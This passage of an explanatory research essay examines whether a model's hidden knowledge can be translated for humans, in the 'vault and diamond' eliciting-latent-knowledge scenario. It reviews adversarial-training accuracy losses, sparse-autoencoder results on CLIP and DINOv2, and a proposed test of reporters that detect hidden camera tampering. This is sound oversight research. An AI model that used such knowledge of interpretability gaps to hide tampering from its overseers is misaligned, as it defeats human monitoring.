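| CIFAR-10, length 0.5 | 9 | −4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | 41 | −7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel value | 10 | −14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel value | 30 | −8.5 points |

The ten most robust ImageNet models averaged 77.9% accuracy on unaltered images, 4.6 points below the median ordinary model trained without extra data and 13.1 points below the best. The matched comparisons control for the network's design but not for its training data or methods. For many ImageNet designs, Bunzel used ordinary networks trained with an older method, so the true loss of accuracy may be larger.

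A classifier can sometimes be made robust without losing accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues describe artificial data on which a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust, but ordinary training finds an accurate one that is not robust. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable if the non-robust features contain information that the robust ones lack, as in the two-feature example.

Adversarial training also takes more computation. The four networks that Reznik and colleagues targeted were trained with three attack steps per weight update, which means roughly four passes through the network instead of one.

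In the two-feature example, adversarial training would make the explanation complete, because the classifier would use only the noisy feature, which people understand. But this removes knowledge from the model instead of translating it. If the only sign of tampering were a faint pattern, an adversarially trained predictor might not represent it, in which case no reporter could recover it.

Training a vision model on human judgements can avoid a loss of accuracy. AligNet, which takes this approach, raised accuracy in most of the one-example tests, perhaps because it mainly reweights information that a model already has. If so, it may also leave in place features that have no human counterpart.

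### What sparse autoencoders recover

Researchers can also try to translate a model without changing it. A sparse autoencoder builds a dictionary of features from a network's internal values. For the values x at one patch of an image, it computes

$$h=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_e(x-b)+c\right),\qquad \hat{x}=W_d\,h+b$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_d is a feature in the dictionary, and h gives the strength of each feature at that patch. Training adjusts the matrices W_e and W_d and the offsets b and c to make the reconstruction x̂ close to x, while encouraging most entries of h to be zero. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a dictionary of 16,384 features for DINOv3, an image model.

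Some of the features are easy to recognise. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) finds features in CLIP for blond hair, land and water backgrounds, and images that contain writing. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) checks features from DINOv2 against a hierarchy of human categories. It finds that 479 of 491,520 dictionary features matched a broad category with a score above 0.99, compared with 6 of 491,520 random directions and none of the model's 61,440 original features.

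The dictionary therefore recovers human concepts that individual units do not represent. These close matches make up only about 0.1% of the dictionary, but the remaining features are not necessarily non-human, since many may represent textures or parts of objects that the hierarchy does not cover.

Reconstruction also involves choosing between long and lossy descriptions. The next table gives results from *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* for the second layer of a CLIP model. Without the autoencoder, the model's loss was about 3.41.

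| Average active features per patch | Variance explained | Loss using the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 81.7% | 4.52 |
| 330 | 85.1% | 4.25 |
| 593 | 90.7% | 3.90 |
| 1,479 | 98.4% | 3.48 |

The layer has only 768 values per patch, so the most accurate description is almost twice as long as the list of values it describes. The shortest description raises the loss by 1.11, so the probability the model assigns to the correct answer typically falls to a third of what it was.

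Autoencoders also leave part of other models' activations unexplained. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026), the best autoencoder for a small version of DINOv2 explained 80.9% of the variance. The unexplained fifth might matter more or less than its size suggests, because variance does not measure how much the model uses a feature. In the two-feature example, the faint feature accounts for 0.5% of the variance in the input but 96% of the evidence. This mismatch is probably smaller inside a trained network, which can amplify the features it uses.

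Even when an autoencoder reconstructs a vision model's activations well, people may not be able to understand its features. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained 27 autoencoders on DINOv2 and two other image models, and these explained 89% to 99% of the variance. A language model wrote a description of a feature based on captions of image patches and the feature's strength at each patch, then used the description to predict the feature's strength in other images. The average correlation between predicted and actual strength ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across the autoencoders.

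Some of this failure may come from captions that leave out visual detail. Chiaburu and colleagues also asked people to do the task for two features, "branches" and "water". People averaged 0.51 and 0.63, compared with 0.66 and 0.88 for the language model, so the model did at least as well as people on these two. Other common measures of interpretability mostly did not agree with this test or with one another. In nine of the autoencoders, about half the features were active at once, so even if each had a clear meaning, a full description would be very long.

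The features may depend on the autoencoder as well as the model. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) note that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points can learn substantially different dictionaries of features. They tested several types of autoencoder on artificial data with known features. One standard type recovered a dictionary of 3,072 features almost perfectly, with an average similarity of 0.98 to the true features, but the average fell to 0.18 for a dictionary of 12,288.

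Choi and colleagues propose calculating the best combination of features separately for each input, instead of using one fixed encoder. Their method recovered the features almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings. On real vision and language models, it made dictionaries from separate runs 17.6% more consistent than the average of six existing methods. Some of what autoencoders leave unexplained may therefore reflect the limits of current tools. But even a dictionary that was identical across runs could contain features that nobody can describe.

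### From labelled photographs to raw sensor data

The vault's predictor learns to output video, so nothing in its training requires it to have a variable for "diamond". But a classifier is trained to produce human labels, so evidence from classifiers could make getting a verdict in human terms look easier than it is.

Evidence from classifiers could also exaggerate how alien a video predictor's features would be. Li, Wang and colleagues found that the non-robust features of supervised networks were much less useful to networks that learn without labels, including those that fill in missing parts of an image. Predicting video is more like filling in missing parts of an image than naming objects. A predictor can also greatly reduce its error by tracking large moving objects, so training encourages it to represent some of the things people care about.

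A predictor can make better predictions by learning details that a classifier can ignore, such as the noise of a particular camera. It may also need to represent causes out of view, such as a thief who will arrive later. We can learn little from single-label photographs about how a model would represent such causes.

The results for DINOv2 are more relevant than those for supervised classifiers because DINOv2 learned without labels. Its dictionary contains some recognisable categories and many features that researchers have not matched to a category. However, people chose and framed its training photographs, and the model does not predict the effects of actions.

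A more direct test would use a simulated vault, where researchers always know the diamond's location. They could train predictors of different sizes on the simulated camera's video, train reporters only on cases that people can judge, and then test the reporters on hidden tampering. They could also measure how long a translator must be to extract the diamond's location accurately from each predictor. If the required length kept growing with the predictor's size, that would support the argument that direct translation eventually becomes more complex than simulating a person.
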